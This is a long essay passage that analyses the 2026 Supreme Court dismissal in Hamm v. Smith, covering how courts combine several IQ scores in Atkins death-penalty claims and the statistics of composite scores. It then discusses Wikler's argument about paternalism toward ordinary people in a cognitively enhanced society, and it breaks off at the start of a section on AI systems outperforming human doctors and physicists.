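Chudy's range extends one standard error of measurement (SEM) on either side of the score, while Fabian and King gave 95 percent confidence intervals. A 95 percent interval for Chudy's score of 72 would run from about 66 to 78. The lawyers and judges still spent years arguing about 69, the lower end of Chudy's range.

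Smith probably did not fake his score of 72. Chudy tested him four years before Atkins, when evidence of an intellectual disability could still count against a defendant, and thought Smith had tried his best. The score may even be too high, because Chudy used an edition of the WAIS published in 1981, whose norms were at least 17 years old. Correcting for their age at the traditional rate of 0.3 points a year would lower the score to about 67. The judge who later ruled for Smith declined to make this correction but noted that it would probably lower his scores.

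### How the lower courts ruled

Alabama defines the first part of intellectual disability as "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning (an IQ of 70 or below)". A prisoner must prove this and the other two parts of the usual definition on the balance of probabilities. Alabama's courts rejected Smith's claim without a hearing because all three of his scores at that time were above 70. The Eleventh Circuit found this unreasonable in 2015, and a federal trial judge, Callie Granade, then heard the evidence.

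King told Judge Granade that five scores, obtained over many years by different examiners, consistently placed Smith just above the range for intellectual disability. In *Smith v. Campbell* (2021), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama, Granade accepted that this counted against Smith. But she did not think his scores were high enough for her to discard the lowest as an outlier or ignore the margin of error. She called it a "close case" and turned to how he had coped with daily life.

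The experts also disagreed about how well Smith functioned in everyday life. On a test of independent living, Fabian found deficits in every area. King used a scale on which Smith rated his own behaviour, and Smith's results were the highest King had seen in a death penalty case. King said Fabian's test was unsuitable, but Granade doubted this criticism because he had vouched for the test in an earlier case. A prison sergeant testified that Smith handed out meals and kept lists with little supervision. Granade gave this testimony little weight because clinicians distrust skills developed in prison as evidence of everyday functioning.

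The state had stronger evidence in one of Fabian's own tests, which put Smith's reading at an eleventh-grade level. Fabian admitted that this was not consistent with intellectual disability. But in 1998 Chudy had described Smith as barely literate. Granade found that Smith had proved all three parts of the definition, and she set aside his death sentence.

The Eleventh Circuit upheld her decision in 2023, but the judges wrote as though Smith only had to show that the bottom of the range for his lowest score was 70 or less. The Alabama Department of Corrections (2023) asked the Supreme Court to overrule Hall and Moore, or at least to clarify that judges may consider several scores together. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2024), the Supreme Court said it could not tell whether the Eleventh Circuit had relied on that score alone or had considered all the scores with the other evidence, and it sent the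 case back for an answer. Ten days later, in *Smith v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit replied that it had taken the second, "holistic" approach, and it rejected any rule that one low score is enough.

### The dismissal by five votes to four

Alabama appealed again, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide "whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of multiple IQ scores" (*Hamm, Commissioner AL DOC v. Smith*, 2025). The federal government had suggested this question at the end of a brief supporting Alabama.

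On 21 May 2026 the justices dismissed the appeal as "improvidently granted", meaning they should not have taken it. They did not announce a vote. The New Republic infers from the four dissents that Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett voted with the three liberal justices to dismiss. Of those five, only Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, explained the dismissal.

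Sotomayor pointed out that Alabama, Smith and the federal government all agreed that no single method exists for weighing several IQ scores. Alabama suggested using an average, a median, a composite, the overlap between error ranges or the highest score alone. All three experts at Smith's hearing had considered the scores alongside other evidence and made a clinical judgment, without using any of these methods. She knew of no state legislature, state court or federal appeals court that required judges to combine scores by formula.

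The justices had a good reason to wait, because any formula they picked in Smith's case would have been one that no witness had defended under questioning.

Sotomayor also thought lower courts could manage without guidance, because Smith's lawyers had found only 43 Atkins cases with multiple scores in the 12 years since Hall. Justice Samuel Alito counted at least 56, including 13 that courts had decided on other grounds or in a different procedural setting. He quoted a federal appeals judge who had written two weeks earlier that judges must be certain of the rule "in a matter of life and death". With so few cases, the Court could probably wait for one with better evidence, although even a few a year are important when each could end in an execution.

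### Two readings of Hall

Alito's dissent relied on a passage in Hall saying that Florida's statute could be constitutional if judges allowed for measurement error. He inferred that a state may still reject the claim of any prisoner who fails to prove an IQ of 70 or below, if its judges take that error into account. He added that nobody in Hall had considered what the prisoner's scores meant together, because Florida had judged each one separately.

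Sotomayor pointed out that all of Hall's admitted scores were above 70, and the Court still ordered Florida to hear evidence about his life. If several scores above 70 could end a claim, Hall should have lost.

Her reading fits the result better. It also explains why the Court criticised Florida for treating a score as final as well as exact. But she did not say how high a set of scores must be before a judge can stop hearing evidence. Smith's lawyer struggled with this question at oral argument. He conceded that several high scores could outweigh a single 71, but then suggested that judges must hear more evidence whenever the range for any score extends below 70.

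Alito illustrated the problem with that second answer by imagining a pupil who takes an IQ test every year and scores 100 five times, in the 90s five times, in the 80s once and 71 once. The 71 is almost certainly a fluke, yet a judge following the Eleventh Circuit's 2023 reasoning would have to treat it as decisive and examine the pupil's daily life. This is a convincing argument against relying on one low score, but the Eleventh Circuit had already abandoned that approach.

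Alito also objected that the appeals judges had accepted that Smith's true IQ "could be" 70 or below, when Smith had to prove that it was. That possibility was only a reason to hear more evidence, but Granade did hear more and found that Smith had proved his case. The remaining dispute is whether evidence of daily life can help prove the first part of the definition.

In Moore, the Court had barred Texas judges from using a prisoner's depression and poor effort to conclude that his true score lay near the top of its range. Alito argued that Granade had made the same mistake in reverse by using Smith's trouble with shopping and bank accounts to lower his IQ. Sotomayor replied that Granade had not altered any score, but had accepted the full error ranges and then asked what all the evidence showed about his intellectual functioning. Sotomayor cited the American Psychological Association's *Brief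 for Amici Curiae* (2025), which called the decision "fully consistent" with clinical principles.

The answer depends on how one reads Alabama's definition. If the bracketed IQ limit of 70 is the requirement itself, Alito is right, because a man with an IQ of 74 does not meet it even if he cannot manage his shopping. If the requirement is very limited intellectual functioning, and an IQ of 70 or below is only the usual sign of it, then his failure at school is evidence too. Alabama's courts have not made IQ scores conclusive, which favours the second reading, though Alito noted that Smith could not name an Alabama case in which a prisoner had won after the court put his IQ above 70.

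Alito also worried about evidence of daily life. Atkins replaced case-by-case judgments about blame with a rule for a whole class. If judges now decide each claim by asking whether a man earned a living or cooked his own food, they return to case-by-case judgments, but about facts less relevant to blame. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to IQ tests, since tasks such as copying designs with blocks have little to do with blame for a murder.

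### Alito's three methods

Alito described three methods from an American Psychological Association handbook and said a court could use any of them. If the result was above 70, the court could reject the claim on that ground alone.

He first described a composite score, which combines the results into one estimate, usually with a narrower margin of error. A court could reject the claim if the composite's entire margin of error lay above 70. If the prisoner did not supply the statistics needed for a composite, the court could use the median (the middle score), as long as the 95 percent intervals of all the scores overlapped. An expert could also judge less formally where the scores clustered.

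Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined this part of Alito's opinion. Roberts and Gorsuch did not join the detailed criticism of how the lower courts handled Smith's scores, but they joined a passage that called the trial judge's analysis unsound. Four justices would therefore let a court reject an Atkins claim on combined scores alone and would have sent Smith's case back to be reconsidered.

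Smith's median is 74. If each test had an SEM of 3, all five intervals overlap between about 72 and 78, so a court could use the median and reject his claim. An expert would probably also place the cluster at about 74 or 75. The mean is 74.6:

(75 + 74 + 72 + 78 + 74) ÷ 5 = 74.6

If the five tests measured the same thing and differed only by chance, the mean score would have an SEM of 3 ÷ √5, or about 1.3, and a 95 percent interval of about 72 to 77. The chance that Smith's true score was 70 or below would be far less than 1 percent, and Alabama's claim that the case was not close would be correct.

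### Why a composite is lower than the average

IQ tests measure slightly different things, so people's scores on different tests are correlated but not identical. This makes a low average across several tests rarer than an equally low score on one. About 45 people in every 1,000 score 74.6 or lower on any one test. Some of them would do better on another test, so fewer than 45 average 74.6 or lower across five. If the correlation between each pair of tests is 0.70, about 26 in 1,000 do.

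An IQ score is a rank, so the composite has to reflect how rare consistently low scores are. Only 26 people in 1,000 score below about 70.9, so the composite is about 70.9, not the five scores' average of 74.6. When scores are consistently above 100, the composite is higher than their average, because consistently high scores are also rare.

Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simple Averaging*, give a formula for this. Each of Smith's tests has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and his scores are 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points below 100, a total of 127. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, *r*, the formula becomes:

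composite = 100 − 127 ÷ √(5 + 20*r*)

With an SEM of 3 on each test, the composite's own SEM is:

3 × √5 ÷ √(5 + 20*r*)

If the correlation is 0.85, the square root of 5 + 17 is 4.69, and 127 ÷ 4.69 is 27.1, so the composite is 72.9. Its SEM is about 1.4. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The table is only an illustration, because nobody gave evidence of the actual correlations between Smith's tests.

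| Assumed correlation between tests | Composite | 95 percent interval | Chance that the true composite is 70 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74.1 | 71.4 to 76.8 | less than 1 percent |
| 0.85 | 72.9 | 70.1 to 75.7 | 2 percent |
| 0.70 | 70.9 | 67.8 to 73.9 | 29 percent |
| 0.60 | 69.2 | 66.0 to 72.4 | 69 percent |

Under Alito's rule for composites, the court can reject Smith's claim if the correlation between the tests is 0.85, because the lower end of the interval is then 70.1. At 0.70, the interval includes 70, so the court cannot reject the claim on the scores alone. The result changes at about 0.84. At 0.60, Smith would probably prove an IQ of 70 or below, even though he never scored below 72.

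It isn't obvious which correlation to use. Full-scale scores from two good tests taken around the same time usually agree closely, which supports a high figure. But Smith took his tests over more than three decades, starting at age eight, and people's ranks shift as they grow up, so the right figure may be lower. If his ability changed in that time, a composite of all five scores might not describe him accurately at any age.

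The composite also depends on the correlation between tests, which is estimated from other people's scores. Smith's answers on the five tests are the same in every row of the table, and only the assumed correlation changes. A court that relied on the composite could therefore spare or execute him because of how consistently other people perform across tests. More accurate testing of Smith would not fix this, because the tests measure ability by rank.

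Sotomayor mentioned a related argument from AAIDD's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that when several scores lie close to the boundary, the true score may be lower than any of them. AAIDD wrongly attributed this to regression to the mean, which implies that a person with a very low score probably has a true score slightly closer to 100. A better reason for AAIDD's conclusion is that people rarely score low on several different tests.

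Alito argued the opposite, that a person's higher scores are more likely to be accurate, again on the ground that people do not score above their ability. Sotomayor quoted an expert who calls this a false belief. In any case, Chudy thought Smith had tried his best on the test that produced the 72, so there is no particular reason to think it was the least accurate.

### Should courts use a composite?

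Few psychologists may know how to calculate a composite score. Weber and colleagues asked people with training in psychology to combine three IQ scores. Of the 75 who knew how the IQ scale works, 58 averaged the scores and got 130, but the composite was 137. None mentioned the correlations between the tests. Nearly everyone surveyed was a student, so experienced forensic psychologists might do better. But an expert who judges informally where scores cluster could easily make the same mistake, which in an Atkins case would make the prisoner look more intelligent than a composite would.

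Weber and colleagues also simulated 10,000 scenarios, and the formula matched the simulated composites almost perfectly. But they calculated those composites by averaging each simulated person's scores and ranking the averages, which is what the formula is meant to reproduce. The simulations therefore confirm the algebra, but do not show that a composite identifies people with intellectual disability better than a median does.

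Alito defined a person's true IQ as the average score they would get if they took an IQ test over and over. The mean of Smith's scores estimates something close to this, whereas a composite estimates his rank across different tests. Both are reasonable quantities, but they can fall on opposite sides of 70, and neither Atkins nor Alabama's definition specifies which one to use.

Weber and colleagues recommend a composite only when the correlations are known or can be estimated sensibly, and suggest a median-based method otherwise. Alito ranked the methods in the same order. But he expected the prisoner to supply the statistics, so a prisoner whose lawyer could not afford a statistician might have to accept a median of 74 when a composite would have let his claim continue.

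Alito wanted clear rules because he feared that a prisoner's life would otherwise depend on which expert the judge believed. Granade had said that Smith's case largely depended on that choice. Experts using a formula would still disagree, partly about which correlation to use, and Alito's third method still relies on an expert's judgment. A composite score would be useful as additional evidence if the expert reported how it changed with the assumptions.

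### Thomas's case for overruling Atkins

Thomas joined Alito's opinion and also wrote his own, arguing that the Court should overrule Atkins. He read the Eighth Amendment as banning savage methods of punishment, such as burning someone alive, but not as limiting which murderers a state may execute. The closest historical exemption he found was the common law's protection of "idiots," whom he took to have IQs of about 25. Smith's scores are about three times that, and his own expert had found that he knew right from wrong.

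Thomas added that Atkins had proved unworkable and that nobody could legitimately rely on it, since murderers do not plan their crimes around it. The long litigation over Smith's scores is some evidence that Atkins is unworkable. But much of that litigation was about how to apply a limit of 70, so it is also evidence against giving the number so much importance.

The strength of the historical argument depends on Thomas's way of reading the Constitution. In Atkins, the Court asked what present standards of decency require, a method Thomas says it has since stopped using. Roper v. Simmons relied on the same method, so Thomas's reasoning would also threaten the ban on executing people for crimes they committed before turning 18.

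He also argued, quoting C. S. Lewis, that Atkins degrades people with mild intellectual disabilities by putting them "on a level with . . . infants, imbeciles, and domestic animals", who could not have known better. His argument has some merit. Supporters of universal legal capacity also argue that denying disabled people responsibility for their acts denies them equal standing.

But a prisoner spared under Atkins remains guilty of murder, and the state can imprison him for life, so the ruling does not treat him as someone who could not have known better. Lewis was criticising the idea that criminals should be cured as patients instead of punished, and a man serving a life sentence is being punished. Courts also give lighter sentences to people of ordinary intelligence who acted under pressure or in a rage, without treating them as infants. Smith made the Atkins claim himself, so it would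 be odd to cite his dignity as a reason to execute him.

No other justice joined Thomas, but Alito warned that the Court might soon receive petitions to overrule Atkins, Hall and Moore if it kept avoiding the questions those cases raised. The federal government had already asked the Court to overrule Hall and Moore. If the Court overruled Atkins, states could still keep their own bans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) notes that Congress can also restrict the federal death penalty further than the Eighth Amendment requires, for example by setting limits for particular IQ scores.

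### Saldaño v. Texas

On 22 June 2026, a month after dismissing Alabama's appeal, the justices refused to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate* (Runnels, 2026) reports that lawyers and experts on both sides agreed that a Texas appeals court should let him present evidence of his disability. According to *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026), experts for both sides had concluded that the law did not allow his execution, but after the refusal Texas will probably execute him.

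The contrast with Smith is hard to defend, even though the justices turn away most petitions and a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling that the prisoner has no disability. The experts disagreed about Smith, and he escaped execution because a federal judge heard them and decided whom to believe. The experts in Saldaño's case agreed, so he needs a court that will hear the evidence, not a better formula for combining his scores.

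## Wikler's thought experiment: ordinary people in a cognitively enhanced society

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it can fall because others improve. Suppose a drug or genetic treatment made most people far more intelligent, while a minority went without it. Nearly every judge, doctor and professor alive today would belong to that minority. The philosopher Daniel Wikler used a society like this to ask whether the enhanced majority could restrict people of ordinary intelligence for their own good.

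### Wikler's argument

In *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), Wikler asked what entitles people of normal intelligence to restrict adults with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good. If the reason is that normal people are better at running their lives, then gifted people should have the same authority over normal people, which hardly anyone accepts. Wikler used this comparison to test whether the usual justification is consistent, and did not propose putting gifted people in charge.

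He went further in a later chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, summarise the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People differ in cognitive ability, and egalitarians need not deny it. They claim only that all competent adults should have the same civic status.
2. Society restricts adults it regards as mentally incompetent. It may bar them from voting or from some financial decisions, or limit where they can go.
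3. Enhancement could produce a large population as far above ordinary people as ordinary people are above those adults.
4. If the present restrictions are justified, the enhanced could therefore justify similar restrictions on ordinary people.

According to Bostrom and Savulescu, Wikler tentatively concluded that the enhanced might have a duty, at least in some circumstances, to treat ordinary people paternalistically. Under such a duty, an enhanced official who let an ordinary man sign away his savings might be failing him, as a bank clerk today would be failing a customer with advanced dementia if she let him do the same.

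Wikler thinks that unenhanced people's loss of rights might be justified. Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, in *Enhancement and Civic Virtue*, accurately list his chapter among works claiming that enhancement might extinguish or devalue those rights, but this makes him sound like an opponent of enhancement.

The premise about present restrictions is weaker than it was in 1979. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects such restrictions altogether, so those who agree with it can reject the premise. Ordinary people would then be safe from such restrictions in any society, but society would also have to respect refusals like that of the man with appendicitis. A less drastic correction is to deny that incompetence is all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* does this and favours limited guardianship. The enhanced would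 then have authority only over particular decisions in ordinary people's lives.

 

### The threshold view and the comparative view

Wikler distinguished two views of what qualifies someone for full civic status, a relativistic view and a threshold view. Applied to a single decision, these are the comparative and threshold views. Let *a* be a person's ability at a task, *d* the ability the task requires, *A* the ability of a more able person, and *g* the smallest gap in ability that gives the more able person authority.

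Threshold view: a person may decide if *a* ≥ *d*

Comparative view: an abler person may decide for her if *A* − *a* ≥ *g*

On the comparative view, cognitively enhanced people would immediately have authority over ordinary people, but so would many people alive today. Michelle M.'s IQ score was 54 points below average. If that gap gave people of average intelligence authority over her, someone with an IQ of 154 would have the same authority over them. About one person in 6,000 scores that high. Hardly anyone would let such a person choose a home for them, just as the judge did not let Michelle's parents decide for her.

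The comparative view also needs a measure of how much ability people have, which an IQ rank does not give. The phrase "as far above" in Wikler's argument therefore has no exact meaning until someone chooses a scale. A defender of the view could measure the gap by counting the mistakes that the abler person would prevent. But ordinary people make few mistakes in easy matters, so the gap would depend partly on how hard the task is.

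A status rule based on IQ would treat ordinary people even worse. Suppose the publisher renorms the test on an almost entirely enhanced population that would average 154 on today's test, with the same spread of scores as ours. A person who scores 100 today would then score 46, the same as Michelle, without having lost any ability.

The threshold view avoids these problems. If an ordinary woman can understand a lease, she may sign it, however clever her neighbours are. But this protects her only as long as the lease remains simple enough for her to understand.

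### Signing a lease in two economies

Suppose we measure ability by how many connected terms a person can follow and weigh after someone explains them patiently. The woman who refused gallbladder surgery can manage 6, an ordinary tenant 15 and an enhanced tenant 60. These numbers are invented, and real ability is not a single quantity, but the example makes the structure of the problem easier to see.

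In a simple economy, a lease has four terms that matter: the rent, the length of the tenancy, who does the repairs and how to end it. In a very complex economy, the rent changes every hour with an index of other prices. The tenant takes on a share of the building's debts, which she can trade, and a late payment changes the cost of her insurance, which changes her rent. She has to understand 40 connected terms to know whether she can afford the flat.

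| | Simple lease, *d* = 4 | Complex lease, *d* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with an IQ of 65, *a* = 6 | May sign | May not decide alone |
| Ordinary tenant, *a* = 15 | May sign | May not decide alone |
| Enhanced tenant, *a* = 60 | May sign | May sign |

The ordinary tenant is equally able in both economies, but on the threshold view she has the same legal position in the complex one as the woman with an IQ of 65. On the comparative view, the economy makes no difference, because the enhanced tenant is 45 terms ahead of her in both. If a gap of 40 is enough, he may choose her flat even when the lease has only four terms.

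On the threshold view, therefore, an ordinary tenant does not become incompetent because her neighbour is more intelligent, but she could if leases became harder to understand. She is competent today partly because people of roughly her ability wrote the rules and had to live by them.

### Who sets the difficulty

Part of a decision's difficulty comes from the decision itself, and part from the institutions around it. Call these *n* and *c*, and let *s* be any extra support the person receives. On the threshold view, she keeps the decision if:

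*a* + *s* ≥ *n* + *c*

For gallbladder surgery, most of the difficulty is in *n*, and enhanced surgeons would hardly change what a patient has to know to refuse. For a lease, almost all of the difficulty is in *c*, because landlords and legislators decide what a lease contains. In an enhanced society, ordinary people would therefore probably keep control over their bodies longer than over their money.

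The enhanced could raise *c* without intending to restrict anyone. If complex leases suited nine tenants in ten, landlords would have little reason to keep offering simple ones. The same majority could then cite ordinary people's unpaid debts as grounds for guardianship. The large size of Wikler's enhanced population therefore matters. Today's most gifted people cannot make everyday life too hard for everyone else, because shops, banks and landlords need ordinary customers.

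Support could offset some of the difficulty. In *They do not want society to regress to accommodate them*, a blog discussion of an extract from Wikler, one reader objected that disabled adults already vote, marry and have careers in a complicated society if they get the support they need. An enhanced majority might also be very good at explaining things. But Anna F.'s case showed that explanation has limits. A tenant who depends on enhanced advisers for every decision also has to trust that they are not steering her.

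Lawmakers can also regulate contracts that become too hard for ordinary people, as they already do by banning unfair terms, requiring plain summaries or giving customers time to change their minds. In England, the impairment requirement lets healthy people sign contracts they cannot follow.

That protection could fail if enhanced clinicians came to regard ordinary intelligence as an impairment. They could then find ordinary tenants incapable even if Parliament left the test unchanged. Lord Stephens's limit on the foresight courts may demand would also give little protection if most people of full capacity were enhanced. Ireland's Act requires no impairment, so an ordinary tenant who could not understand the complex lease would lack capacity to sign it even if clinicians' views did not change.

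### Does liberalism protect ordinary people?

Michael Gentzel replied to Wikler in 2023 that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but does not allow enhanced people to restrict ordinary ones. His reply rejects the comparative view of competence. Whether it also protects ordinary people in a complex economy depends on what competence means.

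If competence means being able to manage one's affairs in one's society, a complex economy could make ordinary people incompetent, and the liberal principle would permit restrictions on them. A fixed standard, such as the one in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), would avoid this. Mill applied his principle of liberty to people "capable of being improved by free and equal discussion". Ordinary people would meet that standard however complicated leases became. Many people with mild intellectual disabilities also meet it, so anyone who uses it to protect ordinary people in Wikler's society should extend the same protection to these people today.

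Mill used the standard to exclude children and also whole peoples whom he called barbarians, and he thought despotism over those peoples legitimate if it aimed at their improvement. He had spent 35 years working for the East India Company, which ruled much of India. His use of the standard is a warning that even a fixed and fairly low threshold gives little protection if the people who apply it have an interest in finding that others fall short.

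### When knowing better is enough

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, the political philosopher Estlund (2019) explains more exactly when one person may take over another's decisions. He holds that preventing someone's mistakes is often not enough to justify interfering with her choices. Parents may interfere with young children because the children's competence is low and interference prevents sufficiently serious mistakes. Estlund calls this exception the competence gap proviso, though he notes that the name is slightly misleading, since a gap alone is not enough. Someone who is already quite competent should still make her own decisions, even if another person would make better ones.

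The ordinary tenant is therefore safe with the simple lease. With the complex lease, she may be below the threshold, and an enhanced guardian might save her from a ruinous mistake, so Estlund's exception could apply. But if a legislature could prevent that mistake by requiring simpler leases, the benefit of taking over her decision would be much smaller than it first appears. Estlund does not discuss this, but his account allows for it, because the improvement has to be large enough to justify interference.

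The rules for leases are political decisions, and Estlund is mainly interested in political power. He considers whether people have a right against asymmetrical subjection, meaning that nobody should have legal power over another person who lacks the same power over them. A society would violate such a right by giving some citizens extra votes or exempting some from laws that bind the rest. An enhanced majority that took away ordinary people's votes would violate it in the first way.

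Estlund doubts that such a right is absolute. A vote affects everyone, so a voter's claim to be left alone is weaker than that of someone deciding about her own life. Almost every country denies children the vote, at least partly because of their limited competence. Defenders of democracy must therefore explain why the usual threshold is justified and a much higher one is not. Estlund thinks they may succeed but cannot avoid the question. The question would be harder to answer in Wikler's society, because the enhanced could say they were only treating ordinary adults as those adults had always treated children.

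A right against asymmetrical subjection would also not stop the enhanced from raising *c*. Suppose everyone has one vote, and the majority votes for a complex system of leases that binds all tenants. No citizen has more legal power than another, and no one is exempt, but ordinary tenants still lose the ability to rent a home without help. Even with equal votes, a permanent minority avoids unequal laws only if the majority chooses not to pass them, and it has even less protection from laws that apply equally to everyone but that only the majority can use without help.

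Estlund's own defence of democracy is more useful here. He holds that the basic political order must be justifiable to people with any reasonable view, including some mistaken ones. If the educated had more votes, a reasonable person could suspect that they were unrepresentative and that their decisions would be skewed. Ordinary people could suspect the same of the enhanced, especially if only the rich had been able to afford the treatment. They could also be suspicious of an economy designed to suit the enhanced.

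Jefferson and colleagues consider a similar danger, an enhanced elite that is expert at politics but uses its skill for its own benefit. They argue that enhancement could also strengthen civic virtues such as tolerance and solidarity, but concede that worries about solidarity are justified if the enhancement is only cognitive. Wikler describes his majority as cognitively enhanced, but not as kinder or fairer than other people.

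### The power to sign and the right to be left alone

Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue that competence combines two rights that philosophers have wrongly treated as having the same basis. One is the power to change what others may do, for example by consenting to an operation. The other is a claim against having others override one's decisions for one's own good. An ordinary tenant in a complex economy may lose some of this protection without losing all her legal power.

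They base the power to consent on the capacity to value. A person values something if she believes it is worthwhile, has fitting emotions about it and treats it as a reason to act. Someone with moderate dementia may still do this. The claim against interference requires the capacity to be responsible for one's actions, which is more demanding and involves much the same abilities that the functional approach requires.

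Bromwich and Millum illustrate this with Medhi, an imaginary man with moderate dementia and leukaemia. He wants to give blood again, as he has for years, although he cannot remember how this differs from giving plasma. They think he can validly consent, and nobody has a good reason to stop him because the donation is not bad for him. He might also want to join a trial of an experimental drug, convinced that it will cure him, although the trial's purpose is to find out how toxic the drug is. He can consent to that too, but others may intervene to protect him.

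The ordinary tenant keeps her capacity to value when leases become more complex. She still knows she wants to live near her sister and have a garden. If she also understands the rights and obligations a lease creates, she can validly agree to it. But if she cannot understand how its terms might affect her, she may lose her claim against interference. Like Medhi, she could then make choices that are good for her, or only slightly bad, while an enhanced guardian blocked the dangerous ones. That is much better than having no legal power, but most adults today would regard it as a serious loss.

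Bromwich and Millum leave the woman with an IQ of 65 a way to keep the stronger right. They say that a responsible person must understand the relevant information "or the implications of their ignorance". A tenant may know that she doesn't understand the lease, that she could lose all her savings and that she could ask for advice. If she signs anyway, she has arguably taken responsibility for the result. Ordinary people already do something similar when they accept an operation or join a pension scheme whose details they could not explain. The woman with an IQ of 65 could often meet this condition too.

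This is probably the best protection against a raised *c* that any of these accounts of competence offers, but it works only if the tenant has a fair idea of how badly things could go. If the complex lease could harm her in ways she cannot grasp even in outline, she does not understand the implications of her ignorance either.

Bromwich and Millum also reject the view, held by many philosophers and clinicians, that riskier decisions require a higher threshold of competence. They argue that risk and complexity are different. They imagine a woman with a mild cognitive impairment and appendicitis, who understands that surgery will probably save her life but cannot follow the small risks and benefits of an extra X-ray. The decision about surgery is riskier, yet she is better able to make it. If risk alone raised the required ability, a landlord could make tenants incompetent by adding a severe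 penalty for late payment to a one-page lease. On their view, the penalty would worsen the consequences of a mistake without making the lease harder to understand.

### Equality above a minimum

John Rawls explained how people of unequal ability can have equal status by comparing them to points inside a circle. Some points are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people are owed equal justice if they have, to a minimum degree, the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good. Having more of either capacity does not give anyone a higher status.

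This is a threshold view of a person's general standing, which does not depend on understanding complex leases. An ordinary person who cannot follow a lease with 40 connected terms can still treat others fairly and have a plan for her life. But equal standing does not establish that she may sign a particular lease. Rawls did not count unrestricted freedom of contract among the basic liberties, and he accepted that people might agree in advance to some paternalism in case they became unable to look after their own interests.

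Critics can also ask why the circle should have that radius. Ordinary philosophers have drawn it to include themselves, and enhanced philosophers might draw a smaller one. McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, raises a similar doubt about moral status, saying it would be "highly serendipitous" if a significant threshold happened to separate conscious fetuses from most human beings with radical cognitive limitations. Rawls's choice is less arbitrary because people need the two capacities to live together on fair terms, and it isn't clear that they need anything further. The enhanced would have to show that fair cooperation requires something ordinary people lack, not merely that the enhanced are better at cooperating.

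Rawls's theory is more helpful on how difficult institutions should be allowed to become. He asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own abilities or place in society. Someone who did not know whether she would be enhanced or ordinary would be reluctant to accept an economy in which ordinary people could not rent a home. She might accept it if it made ordinary people much better off and provided simple leases or reliable support. Raising *c* would then need a justification that ordinary people could share, and it would not be enough that most people could cope.

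In a 2011 article on respect and equality, Ian Carter argued that respect requires officials to treat people above the minimum as opaque, which means not measuring how much ability each one has. The presumption of capacity works in a similar way, since an English assessor needs a reason to doubt someone's capacity before testing it. In a complex economy, officials might think they had reason to doubt the capacity of every ordinary tenant. Carter's argument counts against testing them all and in favour of changing the lease instead. But officials must assess a person's abilities to some extent to find out whether she reaches the minimum. A tenant they choose not to assess, out of respect, can also still sign a lease that ruins her.

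### Newton and other people's property

Thomas Jefferson rejected the comparative view in a February 1809 letter to Henri Grégoire, a French bishop who had sent him a book about the achievements of Black writers. Jefferson had earlier suggested in print that Black people were intellectually inferior. He now wrote that, whatever their degree of talent, "it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of other people's persons or property.

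Jefferson was right, but he went on enslaving people until he died. The principle does not cover who controls the conditions in which people use or develop their abilities. In 1831 Virginia's legislators banned meetings to teach free Black people to read and write, and banned white people from teaching enslaved people for pay. The legislators were lowering *a*, whereas the enhanced landlords raise *c*, but the effect is similar because a person who cannot read a contract is easier to describe as unfit to sign one.

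Newton's career also suggests how abler people could avoid doing this. He ran the Royal Mint for more than 25 years and dealt with difficult questions about metals and exchange rates. A farmer could spend the coins without understanding any of this. An enhanced majority could likewise run a very complicated economy in which an ordinary tenant only had to understand a lease with four terms. The farmer still had to trust the Mint about how much gold was in a guinea, but he could at least weigh the coin. Ordinary tenants would need a similar way to check what the enhanced told them.

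## Human legal capacity beside machines that outperform every human

No drug has produced Wikler's enhanced majority, but machines now outperform people at some of the hardest work people do. Compared with these machines, every human is in the position of Wikler's unenhanced minority, including any judge who would have to rule on a machine's authority. If superior ability gave someone the right to make another person's choices, machines, or the companies that run them, could claim that right over everyone.

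### The gap in late 2026

Medicine is a useful field for comparing machines with humans, because many disputes about capacity concern treatment. In a Microsoft study published in October 2026, the company's diagnostic system and human physicians worked through the same simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

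The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would probably call in specialists for such difficult cases. A simulation also can't show whether patients would do better. An earlier study used real emergency records. The AI model outperformed two experienced physicians while using only the information they had at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

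The gap is wider in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, each of which a world expert could typically solve in a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for under $3 each on average, and 46 without web search. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. They doubt that any physicist could even attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. They also note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize.

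Machines do not yet outperform humans at everything. Chandra and colleagues chose problems that apply known techniques, and in their experience AI agents are still poor at judging which questions are interesting or switching to an easier question when stuck. But someone can claim the right to decide for another person without being better at everything. A machine that predicts the results of an operation far better than the patient and her surgeon already has the kind of advantage that Michelle M.'s parents claimed over her.

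### Why an IQ score cannot express the gap

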